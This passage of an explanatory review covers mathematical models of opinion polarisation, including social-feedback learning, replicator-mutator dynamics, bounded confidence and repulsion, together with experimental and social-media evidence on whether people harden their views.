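People's opinions may harden through biased listening, but also because others approve of what they say. Banisch and Olbrich (2017) modelled this second process in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* as an answer to Abelson's question.

Each person keeps a value for each of two opposed opinions, which records how well it has gone down with others. At each step, a randomly chosen person states one of the two opinions to a random neighbour. The neighbour replies with the opinion they currently favour. The reward is 1 if the two agree and −1 if they don't, and the speaker updates the value of the opinion they stated:

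new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × reward

The value of the other opinion stays the same. A speaker normally states the opinion with the higher value, but one time in ten they try the other one. Their conviction is the difference between the two values, which can reach 2 in either direction.

In the main example, 100 people were placed at random on a square with sides of length 1, and people within 0.175 of each other were neighbours. The learning rate α was 0.05. Convictions weakened at first, because supporters and opponents were mixed at random and most people met as much disapproval as approval. After 2,500 steps, or about 25 statements per person, neighbouring people had sorted into regions that shared an opinion. Convictions inside the regions then grew towards the maximum, while people on the borders remained moderate. One of them ended with six neighbours who held one opinion and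 four who held the other, and slightly preferred the majority's opinion.

Whether the population reached consensus depended heavily on how its ties were arranged. Banisch and Olbrich ran the model 100 times for each of many distances and for populations of 100, 200 and 500. With 500 people and distances between 0.1 and 0.15, almost every network was in one piece, but almost every run ended with both opinions present. At large distances, where nearly everyone was a neighbour of everyone else, runs usually ended in consensus. They then replaced the square with a purely random network of 200 people. Such networks have no local clusters, and they reached consensus whenever they were in one piece.

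### Cohesion

An opinion can survive in a group whose members mostly talk to each other. Banisch and Olbrich take the exact condition from the economist Stephen Morris, who in 2000 studied how a choice spreads through a network when people want to match their neighbours. A group's cohesion is the smallest fraction of ties that any member has within the group. If matching on either opinion is worth the same, two camps can last when both have a cohesion of at least one half. Otherwise some member meets more disapproval than approval, and if they switch, others may follow.

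One of the paper's small networks consists of two groups of seven with three ties between them. Cohesion is the smallest share of ties that any member has inside their own group. Here it is two thirds, which is high enough for two camps to last. Two camps can also last when a single tie joins them. If A has ten friends who hold one opinion, B has two friends who hold the other, and A and B also know each other, then A gets approval ten times in eleven for siding with A's friends, and B gets it two times in three for siding with B's.

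In the town with two districts, everyone has a fraction h / (h + 1) of their ties inside the district, so the cohesion is at least one half when h is at least 1. Apart from the borderline case h = 1, this is the same condition as for opposed extremes under the replicator equation with b = 1. This is expected, since in both models a person gains by agreeing with those around them.

Supporters of an opinion need less cohesion when matching on it has a higher payoff. If the payoff is twice that of the rival opinion, they need a cohesion of only one third, while the rival's supporters need two thirds. One third is also the tipping point of the single-population coordination game with the same payoffs.

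Banisch and Olbrich tested the condition on two random groups that started fully polarised, with ties more likely within groups than across them. They simulated groups of 10 to 500 members for an average of 20,000 statements per person. How often the split survived agreed fairly well with the probability that both groups were cohesive enough. The exception was when cohesion was close to one half and the learning rate α was not very small. A few chance encounters with the other side could then make some members waver, after which the other opinion took over the whole group. Lowering α removed most of this effect.

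### How close this is to the replicator equation

Learning from approval looks like the single learners who follow the replicator equation, and on average it nearly is. Let g be the average approval that an opinion gets from a person's neighbours. Banisch and Olbrich's rule and Cross's rule then give

Banisch and Olbrich: expected change in value = α × (chance of stating the opinion) × (g − its present value)

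Cross: expected change in probability = α × (chance of stating the opinion) × (g − average approval over both opinions)

In both rules, a person learns about an opinion only by using it, and approval above a benchmark strengthens it, but the benchmarks differ. Under Cross's rule, which on average follows the replicator equation, the benchmark is the average approval, and the more popular opinion stays above it until it is the only one left. In Banisch and Olbrich's model, the benchmark is the opinion's own value, and learning stops once that value catches up with the approval the opinion gets. The border resident with six neighbours for and four against gets an average approval of 0.2 for one opinion and −0.2 for the other, so their conviction settles near 0.4 out of 2. A replicator learner with b = 1 in the same fixed position would go to the extreme.

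The model also separates what people say from how strongly they believe it. Under the replicator equation, the chance of choosing an option changes smoothly and can shrink towards zero. In this model, people state their favoured opinion nine times in ten however narrow its lead, and a person whose surroundings change can always rediscover the other opinion. Neighbours hear only the stated opinion, so a person surrounded by lukewarm supporters gets the same approval as one surrounded by fanatics, and reaches the same maximum conviction. In the biased-listening model, by contrast, neighbours at 0.6 give payoffs of only 0.6 and 0.4.

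The model becomes an exact replicator version with two changes. Each person states an opinion with a probability equal to their share, and learns by Cross's rule, with a reward of 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. Their expected change is then α × x × (1 − x) × (2s − 1). In the town with two districts, this gives the pair of equations at the start of this section. Small groups of such learners would still drift by chance, as the commuters did.

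Seeing only each other's yes-or-no actions can move people to extremes. In *The impact of random actions on opinion dynamics*, Leshem and Scaglione (2017) changed the averaging rule so that each person acts yes or no at random, with their opinion as the probability of yes. Others then average these actions instead of the underlying opinions. The expected change in each round is the same as under ordinary averaging, but they prove that in a connected network everyone ends at 0 or everyone ends at 1. The probability of ending at 1 equals the starting average, with each person weighted by their influence. If everyone starts at 0.7, the group has a 30% chance of ending unanimously at 0. The rule produces extreme consensus without any bias, but it cannot produce two camps unless people also ignore actions too far from their own view.

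### Opinions that move with actions

People's public actions may differ from their opinions, and each can change the other. *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models people who each have one of two possible actions and an opinion on a continuous scale. From time to time, a person chooses both together to maximise her payoff. The payoff rises when her action matches those of her neighbours, when her opinion is close to theirs, and when her action fits her opinion. The parameter λ sets how much actions count, and β sets how much opinions count.

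When people want to match each other's actions, extreme consensus is always an equilibrium, as in the other models. Two camps can also last, but a threshold of one half for the weight people give their own camp is no longer enough. When λ and β are both one half, the camps are guaranteed to last if everyone gives more than two thirds of their weight to their own camp. The threshold is higher because people average their opinions with everyone they know, including the other side, which weakens their attachment to their camp's action.

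This averaging also makes people's opinions less extreme than their actions. If λ is one half and everyone gives 80% of their weight to their own camp, the two camps act in opposite ways, but their opinions settle at about 0.86 and 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 1. An observer who saw only the actions would overestimate how divided the town is.

Liang and colleagues also consider people who want to act differently from their neighbours, such as drivers avoiding a crowded road. Two camps then last when people have few ties inside their own camp, as with the two troops of monkeys that played Hawk-Dove only against each other. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.6, the split is guaranteed to last if each person gives less than 9% of their weight to their own camp. It also lasted in a simulation with two groups of 15 and no ties inside either. But even these people can all settle on the same action and opinion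 if opinions count for enough. With λ = 0.5 and two equally good options, this can happen whenever β is above 0.5, because the wish to share their neighbours' opinion then outweighs the wish to act differently.

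## What holds opinions short of the extreme

When people harden by agreeing with those around them, the replicator equation moves their opinions to 0 or 1, because its only resting points between the ends are unstable. An opinion can settle at 0.8 or 0.9 only if something else pulls it back. For example, people may change sides for no particular reason, hold on to a private conviction, or gain from being unusual. The effect of these forces depends on how strong they are compared with the hardening.

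### Random switching

Suppose people also change sides at random, at a rate m in each direction, whatever the payoffs. If x is the share who hold opinion A, then A loses m × x to B and gains m × (1 − x) from B. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* adds these two flows to the replicator equation:

rate of change of x = x × (f_A − F) − m × x + m × (1 − x)

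This is the replicator-mutator equation, named after the mutations that the extra terms represent in biology. In a coordination game of strength k, the payoff difference between A and B is k × (2x − 1), so the replicator part is k × x × (1 − x) × (2x − 1). The switching terms add up to −m × (2x − 1). Taking out the common factor gives

rate of change of x = (2x − 1) × [k × x × (1 − x) − m]

The product x × (1 − x) is never above ¼. If m is k/4 or more, the bracket is therefore never positive, and x returns to one half from either side. If m is below k/4, the bracket is positive near one half and negative near the ends, so x leaves the middle and stops where the bracket is zero:

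x = ½ ± ½ × √(1 − 4m / k)

For k = 1 and m = 0.09 the square root is 0.8, so the two stable states are 0.1 and 0.9.

| Switching rate m (k = 1) | Stable states |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.99 |
| 0.09 | 0.10 and 0.90 |
| 0.16 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| 0.21 | 0.30 and 0.70 |
| 0.24 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 0.25 or more | 0.50 only |

Below the threshold, switching doesn't keep a population moderate. With m = 0.09, a population that starts at 0.55 still goes to 0.9. *Markovian Switching of Mutation Rates in Evolutionary Network Dynamics* (2020) gives the same threshold for a game in which matching pays 1 and failing to match pays b. In that game k = 1 − b, so the two opposed states merge when m reaches (1 − b) / 4. When people lose less by disagreeing, less switching is enough to keep them in the middle.

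The threshold exists because a coordination game has two stable states to begin with. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) covers a game with only one, in which not contributing always gives a higher payoff. Everybody stops contributing if there is no switching. Switching keeps some contributors in the population, and the mixture moves smoothly towards an even split as switching becomes more frequent.

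When the two options are unequal, switching can move a population away from the worse one. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* (Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok, 2005) considers the game in which matching on A has twice the payoff of matching on B. Above a switching rate of about 0.11, the stable state near B disappears. At a rate of 0.12, a population that starts with 30% on A ends with about 94% on A, whereas without switching it would all end on B.

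### Switching and two camps

For polarisation, two groups must be in different stable states at once. Adding the switching terms to the equations for the two districts that hear each other shows that this is harder than keeping one population near an extreme. If the districts are mirror images, the game they play has a strength of only (h − 1) / (h + 1), because each hears some opposition. The split must also survive a small shared leaning, which requires

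m < (h − 1)² / (4 × h × (h + 1))

Random switching ends a split between districts at a lower m than it ends a leaning they share. A split can last up to m = 0.178 for h = 9 and m = 0.083 for h = 3, whereas a shared leaning can last up to m = 0.25. With m = 0.09, the town with h = 9 can stay split, at 0.87 and 0.13, but in the town with h = 3 both districts end near 0.9 or both near 0.1.

### Exploration and noise in learners

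For a single learner, the closest thing to switching is exploration, which means sometimes trying an option regardless of what she has learned. Take a group of like-minded people who learn by Cross's rule, with a reward of 1 when the other person agrees and 0 otherwise. Each picks at random a fraction q of the time. If x is their learned leaning towards A, the chance that they choose A is

c = (1 − q) × x + q / 2

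The leaning stops changing when the average gain from choosing A, c² × (1 − x), equals the average gain from choosing B, (1 − c)² × x. Combining the two equations gives either c = ½ or

c × (1 − c) = q / 2

This is the balance condition for random switching with k = 1 and m = q / 2. If people pick at random 18% of the time, their choices settle at 90% for one option, while their learned leaning towards it reaches 98.8%. Exploration therefore makes them look more open-minded than they are. It removes the two opposed states only when at least half of all choices are random.

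Noise gives the share a small random push at every moment, instead of a steady flow in both directions. In Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok's comparison, steady switching below the threshold lets the starting point decide for good which state a population reaches, whereas with noise a population eventually visits every state and the starting point stops mattering. In the coordination game with k = 1, their formula still puts the most likely states at exactly 0 and 1. With a noise strength of 0.01, the ends are about 23 times as likely as the middle. This kind of noise makes people change extremes from time to time but doesn't make them moderate.

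People also differ in how readily they change their minds. Hussein's *An Individual-Based Evolutionary Dynamics Model for Networked Social Behaviors* gives each person their own rewards and switching rate, and adds a pull towards the neighbours' inclinations. The model builds on an earlier one that uses a single rate for a whole population. In an example with 50 options, a very low rate left one dominant option, while a very high rate left all 50 with nearly equal shares.

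### Groups that want to sound different

Kauhanen (2020), in *Replicator–mutator dynamics of linguistic convergence and divergence*, applies the replicator-mutator equation to speech. People tend to talk like their own group and unlike rival groups. Let x be the share of one group's speech that uses a certain pronunciation, and y the share in the other group. In the first group, the payoffs are

payoff of the pronunciation = x + σ × x × (1 − y)

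payoff of its rival = (1 − x) + σ × (1 − x) × y

The first term rewards sounding like one's own group, and the second, with relative strength σ, rewards sounding unlike the other group. The second term includes the group's own share because a pronunciation can mark a group only if the group uses it. Switching represents mishearing, slips of the tongue and borrowing. Here it occurs when a pronunciation is passed on, so it increases with the payoff, but at σ = 0 the equation reduces exactly to (2x − 1) × [x × (1 − x) − m].

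Kauhanen proves which states are stable when the two groups and the two pronunciations are interchangeable. For σ = 1 they are:

| Switching rate m | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Above 0.286 | Both groups use both pronunciations equally |
| 0.162 to 0.286 | The groups favour different pronunciations |
| Below 0.162 | The groups favour different ones or the same one, depending on the start |

In general, the groups can differ as long as m is below (σ + 1) / (3σ + 4), which is ¼ when σ is zero and rises towards ⅓ as σ grows. So a split survives more switching than agreement does. This is the reverse of the result for the two districts, because contact with the other group now pushes people away from that group.

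Kauhanen compared the model with data that the linguist Penelope Eckert collected at a Michigan high school in the 1980s. The pupils divided into "jocks", whose social life centred on school activities, and "burnouts", who disliked school. The vowel in words such as "cup" was moving further back in the mouth. Burnouts used the newer pronunciation 59% of the time and jocks 43%. Kauhanen estimated m from an experiment on how often American listeners mistake one vowel for another, which gave 0.23. Because this is below ¼, the model allows a lasting difference between the two groups for any positive σ.

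The size of the difference fits less well. With m = 0.23, the model predicts groups at 0.36 and 0.64 or further apart, a gap of at least 28 points, compared with 16 in the data. Kauhanen notes that m = 0.25 would fit if σ were about 0.1, which would make the wish to sound like one's own group about ten times as strong as the wish to sound unlike the other. The estimate of m is so close to the threshold that a small error would change the conclusion.

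The two-group model also cannot explain why the burnouts were ahead rather than the jocks. Kauhanen added adults as a third group, who at first rarely used the newer vowel, and let burnouts distance themselves from adults more than jocks did. In simulations from random starts, most or all runs ended with the burnouts ahead, but only when σ was above roughly 3 and the difference in attitudes to adults was similarly large. Such a σ is far above the 0.1 that fits the size of the gap, although the two versions of the model are not directly comparable.

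### Attachment to a private conviction

The switching terms, m × (1 − 2x), equal 2m × (½ − x), which is a pull towards one half. Random switching therefore has the same effect as attachment to a neutral conviction. Convictions need not be neutral, so a more general pull is a × (u − x), where u is the person's private conviction and a is the strength of their attachment to it.

If everyone in a group has a conviction of 0.7, with k = 1 and a = 0.18, the group's opinion can rest at about 0.95 or about 0.18. So people who privately lean towards closing the main street can end up opposing it as a group if their stated opinions start low enough. The lower resting point disappears only when a is above about 0.21.

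Albi, Piu and Reynolds (2026), in *Kinetic modeling for evolutionary opinion games with replicator-driven strategies*, apply the replicator rule to a person's willingness to compromise instead of to their opinion. Each person has a public opinion v, a private conviction u that never changes, and a willingness to compromise s between 0 and 1. When they meet someone with opinion v* and willingness s*, their opinion becomes

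new v = v + α × [s × (v* − v) + (1 − s) × (u − v)] + a random term

where α is a step size. The random term averages zero and vanishes at the ends of the scale. Suppose Dan's public opinion is 0.7, his conviction is 0.9 and his willingness is 0.5. If he meets Ana, at 0.3, the other person pulls him down by 0.4 and his conviction pulls him up by 0.2. With α = 0.2 and no random term, he moves to 0.68. Albi and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1, but the rule has the same form on the scale from 0 to 1.

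Without the random term, the new opinion always lies within the range of v, v* and u. So, as under the averaging rule, no one's opinion can become more extreme than the opinions and convictions already present.

The person's willingness changes by the replicator rule, with step size β:

new s = s + β × s × (1 − s) × G

G = s* × (J_CC − J_SC) + (1 − s*) × (J_CS − J_SS)

Here J_CS is the payoff for compromising with someone stubborn, and the other three follow the same pattern. G is the payoff advantage of compromising over being stubborn. If the payoffs are constant, the four cases for two types reappear as four long-run regimes:

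| Compromise's lead when rare | Compromise's lead when common | Attitudes in the long run | Where opinions settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Everyone compromises | Around one shared value |
| Negative | Negative | Everyone is stubborn | Around each person's own conviction |
| Positive | Negative | Both attitudes persist | Between the average opinion and each person's conviction |
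| Negative | Positive | Everyone compromises if average willingness starts above a tipping point, otherwise everyone is stubborn | As in the first or second row |

These outcomes assume that nobody starts out completely stubborn or completely compliant, because the replicator rule never changes such people.

Both attitudes persist in the third regime because everyone faces the same G, which depends only on the population's average willingness. By the ratio law, everyone's odds of compromising are therefore multiplied by the same factor. When the average reaches the balance point, G is zero and everyone stops changing, wherever they are. Suppose the balance point is 0.5, and half the people start with a willingness of 0.2 and half with 0.6. They end at 0.29 and 0.71, which average 0.5.

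This difference also pulls the average public opinion towards the convictions of those who compromise less. If the half more willing to compromise has convictions of 0.9 and the stubborn half 0.1, the average conviction is 0.5, but the average public opinion settles at 0.33. The stubborn half moves only from 0.1 to 0.17, while the willing half moves from 0.9 to 0.50.

### When compromise wins

If everyone ends up compromising, one might expect the average opinion to match the average conviction. Albi and colleagues show that it generally does not. While people are still partly stubborn, their convictions pull the average public opinion towards the average conviction. Once they only compromise, each person just moves towards the average, so the average itself stops changing. If willingness and conviction are unrelated at the start,

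final average opinion = average conviction + (starting average opinion − average conviction) × e^(−I / T)

where T is the time scale on which opinions change and I is the average stubbornness, 1 − s, added up over all time.

Suppose the average conviction is 0.5, the average public opinion starts at 0.8, everyone starts with s = 0.5, and G is always 1. If attitudes and opinions change equally fast, the exponential is one half, and the average opinion ends at 0.65. If attitudes change ten times faster, it ends at 0.78, because stubbornness disappears before convictions have much effect. If they change ten times more slowly, it ends at 0.50. So when people quickly become willing to compromise, the average public opinion stays near its starting value, even if few people privately share it.

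Albi and colleagues also let payoffs depend on opinions. Compromising then reduces a person's payoff more the further they are from the opinions of others, and stubbornness reduces it more the further they are from their own conviction. In this version's lasting states, people are generally either fully compromising or fully stubborn. If both kinds are present, the average opinion equals the average conviction of the stubborn people. The compromisers gather around that value, so a stubborn minority at 0.9 would draw everyone else to 0.9. Albi and colleagues do not establish which of these possible states a population reaches.

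### Payoffs for being rare

A reward for holding an unusual opinion also works against hardening. In the simplest case, it reduces the payoff difference k × (2x − 1) by c × (2x − 1). If c is smaller than k, opinions still go to 0 or 1, but more slowly. If c is larger, they go to one half. For opinions to stop at 0.9, the reward would have to grow faster than this as the opposing opinion becomes rarer. Even when the average opinion is one half, individuals need not be moderate. When Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok let each player in Hawk-Dove use any mix of the two behaviours, the average settled at the balance point but the players kept a broad range of mixes.

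### Moderate opinions or milder extremes

Random switching mostly moves the extremes inwards. For the two stable states to lie between 0.3 and 0.7 without merging, m has to be between 0.21 and 0.25 times k. With less switching, opinions are stronger, and with more, everyone becomes neutral. Attachment to a neutral conviction has the same narrow range, and rewards for rarity can give a moderate average even though individuals are committed. The compromise model is the only one here that keeps individuals at different moderate opinions over a wide range of payoffs, partly because its people never harden. If their convictions are at opposite extremes and stubbornness dominates, their opinions return to those extremes.

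## Evidence from people and rival explanations

The forces that keep opinions from reaching the extreme matter only if people's opinions become more extreme in the first place. Rival explanations of divided opinion don't assume that people who agree make each other more extreme, and they make different predictions about what happens when one person hears another's view. Researchers have tested some of these predictions in experiments and others on social media feeds.

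### Ignoring, repelling and sorting

Under bounded confidence, people average only with those whose views are already close to their own. Kann and Feng (2023), in *A Repulsive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics in Polarized Communities*, set out the version by Hegselmann and Krause:

new opinion of person i = mean of all the opinions i hears that are less than c away from i's own

The mean includes the person's own opinion, and c is the confidence bound. Suppose the four residents in the main street debate start at 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and all know each other. With c = 0.15, Ana and Ben listen only to each other, as do Chloe and Dan, and the two pairs settle at 0.35 and 0.65. With c = 0.25, Ben and Chloe also listen to each other, and all four reach 0.5 in three rounds. A smaller bound generally leaves more clusters. Like plain averaging, the rule never moves anyone outside the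 range of the group's starting opinions. It also predicts that people do not react at all to opinions further than c from their own.

Repulsion models replace this indifference with a push, which Starnini and colleagues call distancing. In *Polarization in Attraction-Repulsion Models* by Cornacchia, Singer and Abbe (2020), two randomly chosen people meet, one with a lower opinion x and one with a higher opinion y. If the gap between them is at most τ, they move towards each other. If it is larger, they move apart:

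new x = x − μ × x

new y = y + μ × (1 − y)

With τ = 0.35 and μ = 0.5, Ana at 0.3 and Dan at 0.7 differ by more than τ, so a conversation moves them apart, to 0.15 and 0.85. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that the population always ends either in consensus or with everyone at 0 or 1, so the moderate clusters of bounded confidence cannot last. In their simulations, opinions started evenly spread, and each meeting halved either the gap between two people or their distances to opposite ends. Large populations polarised when τ was below about 0.53 and reached consensus at 0.5 when it was above.

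In Kann and Feng's model, people repel each other because of a particular relationship, not because their opinions are far apart. They had in mind members of the US Congress who want to stand apart from certain colleagues. If two people with a repelling tie start at 0.4 and 0.5, with c = 0.3, they move to 0.3 and 0.6, where they are exactly c apart and ignore each other. In both models, contact between opponents creates the extremes, so keeping the camps apart would prevent polarisation. Under biased listening, by contrast, such contact slows or reverses the hardening of opinions.

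Sorting changes which people are grouped together without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose Ana and Dan live in the north of the town and Ben and Chloe in the south, and average support is 0.5 in both districts. If Ben and Dan swap houses, the averages become 0.35 and 0.65. People can sort themselves in the same way when they choose friends, parties and news feeds. Under sorting alone, the gap between groups should widen while the distribution of opinions in the whole population stays the same.

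The table compares how a resident at 0.6 reacts to one other person. Under averaging, she moves a quarter of the way toward the other person. The bounds c and τ are both 0.35, and μ is 0.25. Under biased listening, b is 1 and she weights herself and the other person equally.

| Rule | Hears 0.55 | Hears 0.9 | Hears 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Bounded confidence | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
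| Repulsion | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Sorting | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Biased listening | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

A person becomes more extreme after hearing a milder ally only under biased listening, and after hearing an opponent only under repulsion.

### Reading mixed evidence

A 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper inspired the biased-listening rule. Guess and Coppock repeated it in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018) and describe the original in an online appendix. Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the opposite. For each study, the student first saw a card with the results and then one with the methods and criticisms.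 After each card, students rated how much their attitude had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.

| Average reported change | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the study that found deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Results of the study that found none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details of the study that found deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details of the study that found none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

After seeing only the results, both groups reported moving in the direction of each study, but further when it agreed with them. The biased-listening rule predicts this when bias is strong. After seeing the details, both groups reported that each study had strengthened their original view, whichever way the study pointed. The rule cannot produce this, because under it evidence against a side never strengthens that side. Dorst's account, in which people's views harden because they find flaws in the studies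 they dislike, fits the second stage better.

These numbers are the students' own reports of how they had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found polarisation in reported change on capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared measured opinions before and after reading has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation occurs but is infrequent. They distinguished people who went from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who started neutral and formed a view. They also suggested that thinking about the topic, rather than the new evidence, causes polarisation. If so, some people's views would harden without any influence from neighbours, whereas in the network models views harden because of what people hear.

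Guess and Coppock's main objection is that the original experiment had no control group. Everyone read the same mixed evidence, so the experiment can't show what they would have reported after reading something else. In their own online version in 2014, they randomly gave each participant one of six pairs of reports, in which each report was for deterrence, against it or inconclusive. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the number of participants as 686.

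The 118 people who received one report for and one against, exactly as in the original experiment, reported even more polarisation than the Stanford students. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. But when Guess and Coppock compared the randomly assigned groups' opinions on a seven-point scale, they found no polarisation, which would require supporters and opponents to move in opposite directions. They estimated that mixed evidence left support for the death penalty higher than inconclusive evidence did, by 0.19 points among supporters and 0.06 among opponents. It also raised belief in deterrence, by 0.28 and 0.30 points respectively.

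The experiment could still have missed a slight hardening of opinions. If people weight the evidence as heavily as their own opinion and b is 2, one round of balanced evidence should raise a typical supporter's attitude by about 0.2 points and lower a typical opponent's by about 0.2. With standard errors of 0.16 and 0.10, the estimates narrowly rule out this shift for opponents but not for supporters. If people give the evidence less weight, the predicted shift is smaller and the experiment could not detect it. If b is 1, balanced evidence should not change anyone's opinion.

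The one-sided reports give some indication of b. Under strong bias, evidence for a person's own side should move her further than evidence against it. With equal weights, a supporter at 0.68 would move by 0.10 after a supporting report and 0.06 after an opposing one when b is 2, by 0.13 and 0.16 when b is 1, and by 0.16 and 0.34 when b is 0. Guess and Coppock estimated that one report shifted belief in deterrence by the following amounts.

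| Starting view | Report for own side | Report against own side |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Opponents | 0.20 | 0.31 |

In both groups, people moved further when the evidence contradicted them. This points to weak or intermediate bias, or to none. The standard errors are about 0.1, and people near the end of a scale have little room to move further out, so the evidence is only suggestive. But the people who judged the opposing study to be worse still moved towards its conclusion, so people who rate evidence as poor do not necessarily ignore it.

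Two more experiments by Guess and Coppock reached similar results on other topics. In one, 2,122 Americans in a nationally representative sample saw invented evidence about gun laws shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. In the other, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Videos in favour of a rise increased the wage participants wanted by $0.60 among those who had opposed a rise and $1.40 among those who had supported one. Videos against a rise lowered it by $0.70 and $1.70 respectively. Over all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, corrections of false claims had seemed to backfire. Guess and Coppock cite work by Wood and Porter, who ran 36 versions of that experiment and found a backfire in only one.

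These results count against repulsion, at least for written evidence and videos, and against strong bias. They are weaker evidence about b = 1, because under that rule people harden through repeated contact with allies, and the participants had no such contact. Guess and Coppock caution that people may react differently in bitter disputes, where the two sides insult each other. An average shift towards the evidence also doesn't prove that nobody moved the other way.

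### Hearing one other person

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested repulsion between people more directly in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*. In their first experiment, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen gave their opinions on 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student then saw one anonymous person's opinion on one issue, rated how much they would probably like that person, and gave their own opinion again. They did this seven to nine times, with a new person and issue each time, for a total of 617 exchanges.

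Students moved further towards the other person the larger the initial gap was. According to the fitted curve, those 20 points away moved 2 points closer, those 50 away moved 10 closer and those 80 away moved 17 closer. At large distances, repulsion predicts movement away from the other person and bounded confidence predicts no movement, so the result supports plain averaging rather than either of these models.

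The second experiment tested whether people move away only from the opinions of those they dislike. It had 100 students interact in pairs over a computer network, in 850 exchanges. In about half of these, the researchers tried to create dislike by revealing that the partner studied a different subject, had defected in a game of trust or had sent an insulting message. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7% of students in these exchanges moved away from it, compared with 7.4% in the others, a difference that was not significant. About a third moved closer in both cases, and the rest did not move.

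However, this was a weak test of dislike. The average rating of the partner was 57 out of 100 with the manipulation and 60 without it, so most students still mildly liked a person who had supposedly wronged them. The experiments also deliberately left out group labels, which were present in earlier studies that had reported repulsion. Takács and colleagues explain that those studies were flawed too, because participants saw the opinions of the opposing group together with those of more extreme members of their own group. Participants who became more extreme may have been moving away from the opposing group or towards their own. Moving towards one's own group is assimilation, so these studies do not show that people repel each other.

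The evidence against bounded confidence is less consistent. Older experiments summarised in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* found that opinion change grows with the distance between views up to a point and then shrinks. This fits a softer version of bounded confidence, in which people discount distant views without ignoring them. Takács and colleagues also found that, in exchanges without induced dislike, the shift did not grow linearly with distance, though it stayed positive at large distances.

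Neither experiment is a good test of hardening. In the first, students who already agreed perfectly with the other person moved 4 points away on average. Some might have hardened, as they would under biased listening after hearing a mild ally. But at a distance of zero, any change counts as moving away, so ordinary inconsistency in people's answers produces the same result. The analysis concerned distance from the other person, so it did not show whether these students moved towards the nearer end of the scale or equally in both directions, which would distinguish the two explanations.

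### Likes and expression

In the approval models, people strengthen whichever opinion earns them agreement. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn from likes, a visible measure of approval. They analysed more than a million posts by about 4,000 users of Instagram and three discussion forums on fashion and gardening. In their model, a person posts sooner when recent posts have earned many likes, because waiting then means missing more likes.

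This model described the timing of posts better than a constant posting habit for about 70% of Instagram users. People posted about 18% sooner, or roughly eight hours, when the average reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%. To test cause and effect, the researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes for 25 minutes. The software gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

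Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared seven models on posts by 2,696 Twitter users. They analysed 1,138 users first, then preregistered the analysis and repeated it on the other 1,558. The best model combined learning from likes with habit, the tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace whatever the response. More frequent posters showed more signs of habit. Younger people and women responded more to likes, and older people and men relied more on habit.

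Both studies support the learning assumption behind the approval models, but they concern how often people post. The replicator equation describes competition between the shares of at least two options, and a person can post twice as often about gardening without changing any opinion. If habit governs what people say as well as when they say it, they would adapt to a new circle of friends more slowly than the models imply.

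Posts attract different amounts of approval depending on their content. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an analysis of Twitter debates by Brady and colleagues, in which each word that was both moral and emotional raised a post's expected number of retweets by about 20%. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether users learn from this approval. Across 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users, people who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. In two experiments with 240 participants in total, people also learned to choose outraged posts when these earned more approval.

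This study is the closest evidence for the approval models, because outraged and calm posts compete for a share of what a person says. Users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage and responded less to feedback. A replicator learner behaves similarly, changing slowly once one option already has a high share. But the study measured what people expressed, and a person can learn to sound angrier without holding a stronger view on the issue.

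Even if a study finds that approval matters, there may be other explanations. *Opinion Homogenization and Polarization*, by Konovalova and Le Mens, describes three models in which people judge what they hear without bias and still come to agree with those around them. In one, approval influences what people say. In another, the strongest argument a person hears has the most influence. Suppose arguments on both sides are equally good on average, and a newcomer to the town hears seven for closing the street and three against. The strongest argument then has a 70% chance of being for closing it.

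The third model builds on the fact that people avoid whatever has disappointed them. A newcomer who hears a poor argument against closing the street may stop listening to opponents and never learn that they have better ones. But if most people she knows support the closure, she cannot avoid their arguments, so she soon corrects a bad first impression of their side. In all three models, a close-knit group can become more uniform and unconnected groups can move apart. Two camps on a network could therefore result from biased listening or from several processes that involve no bias.

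### Changing the feed

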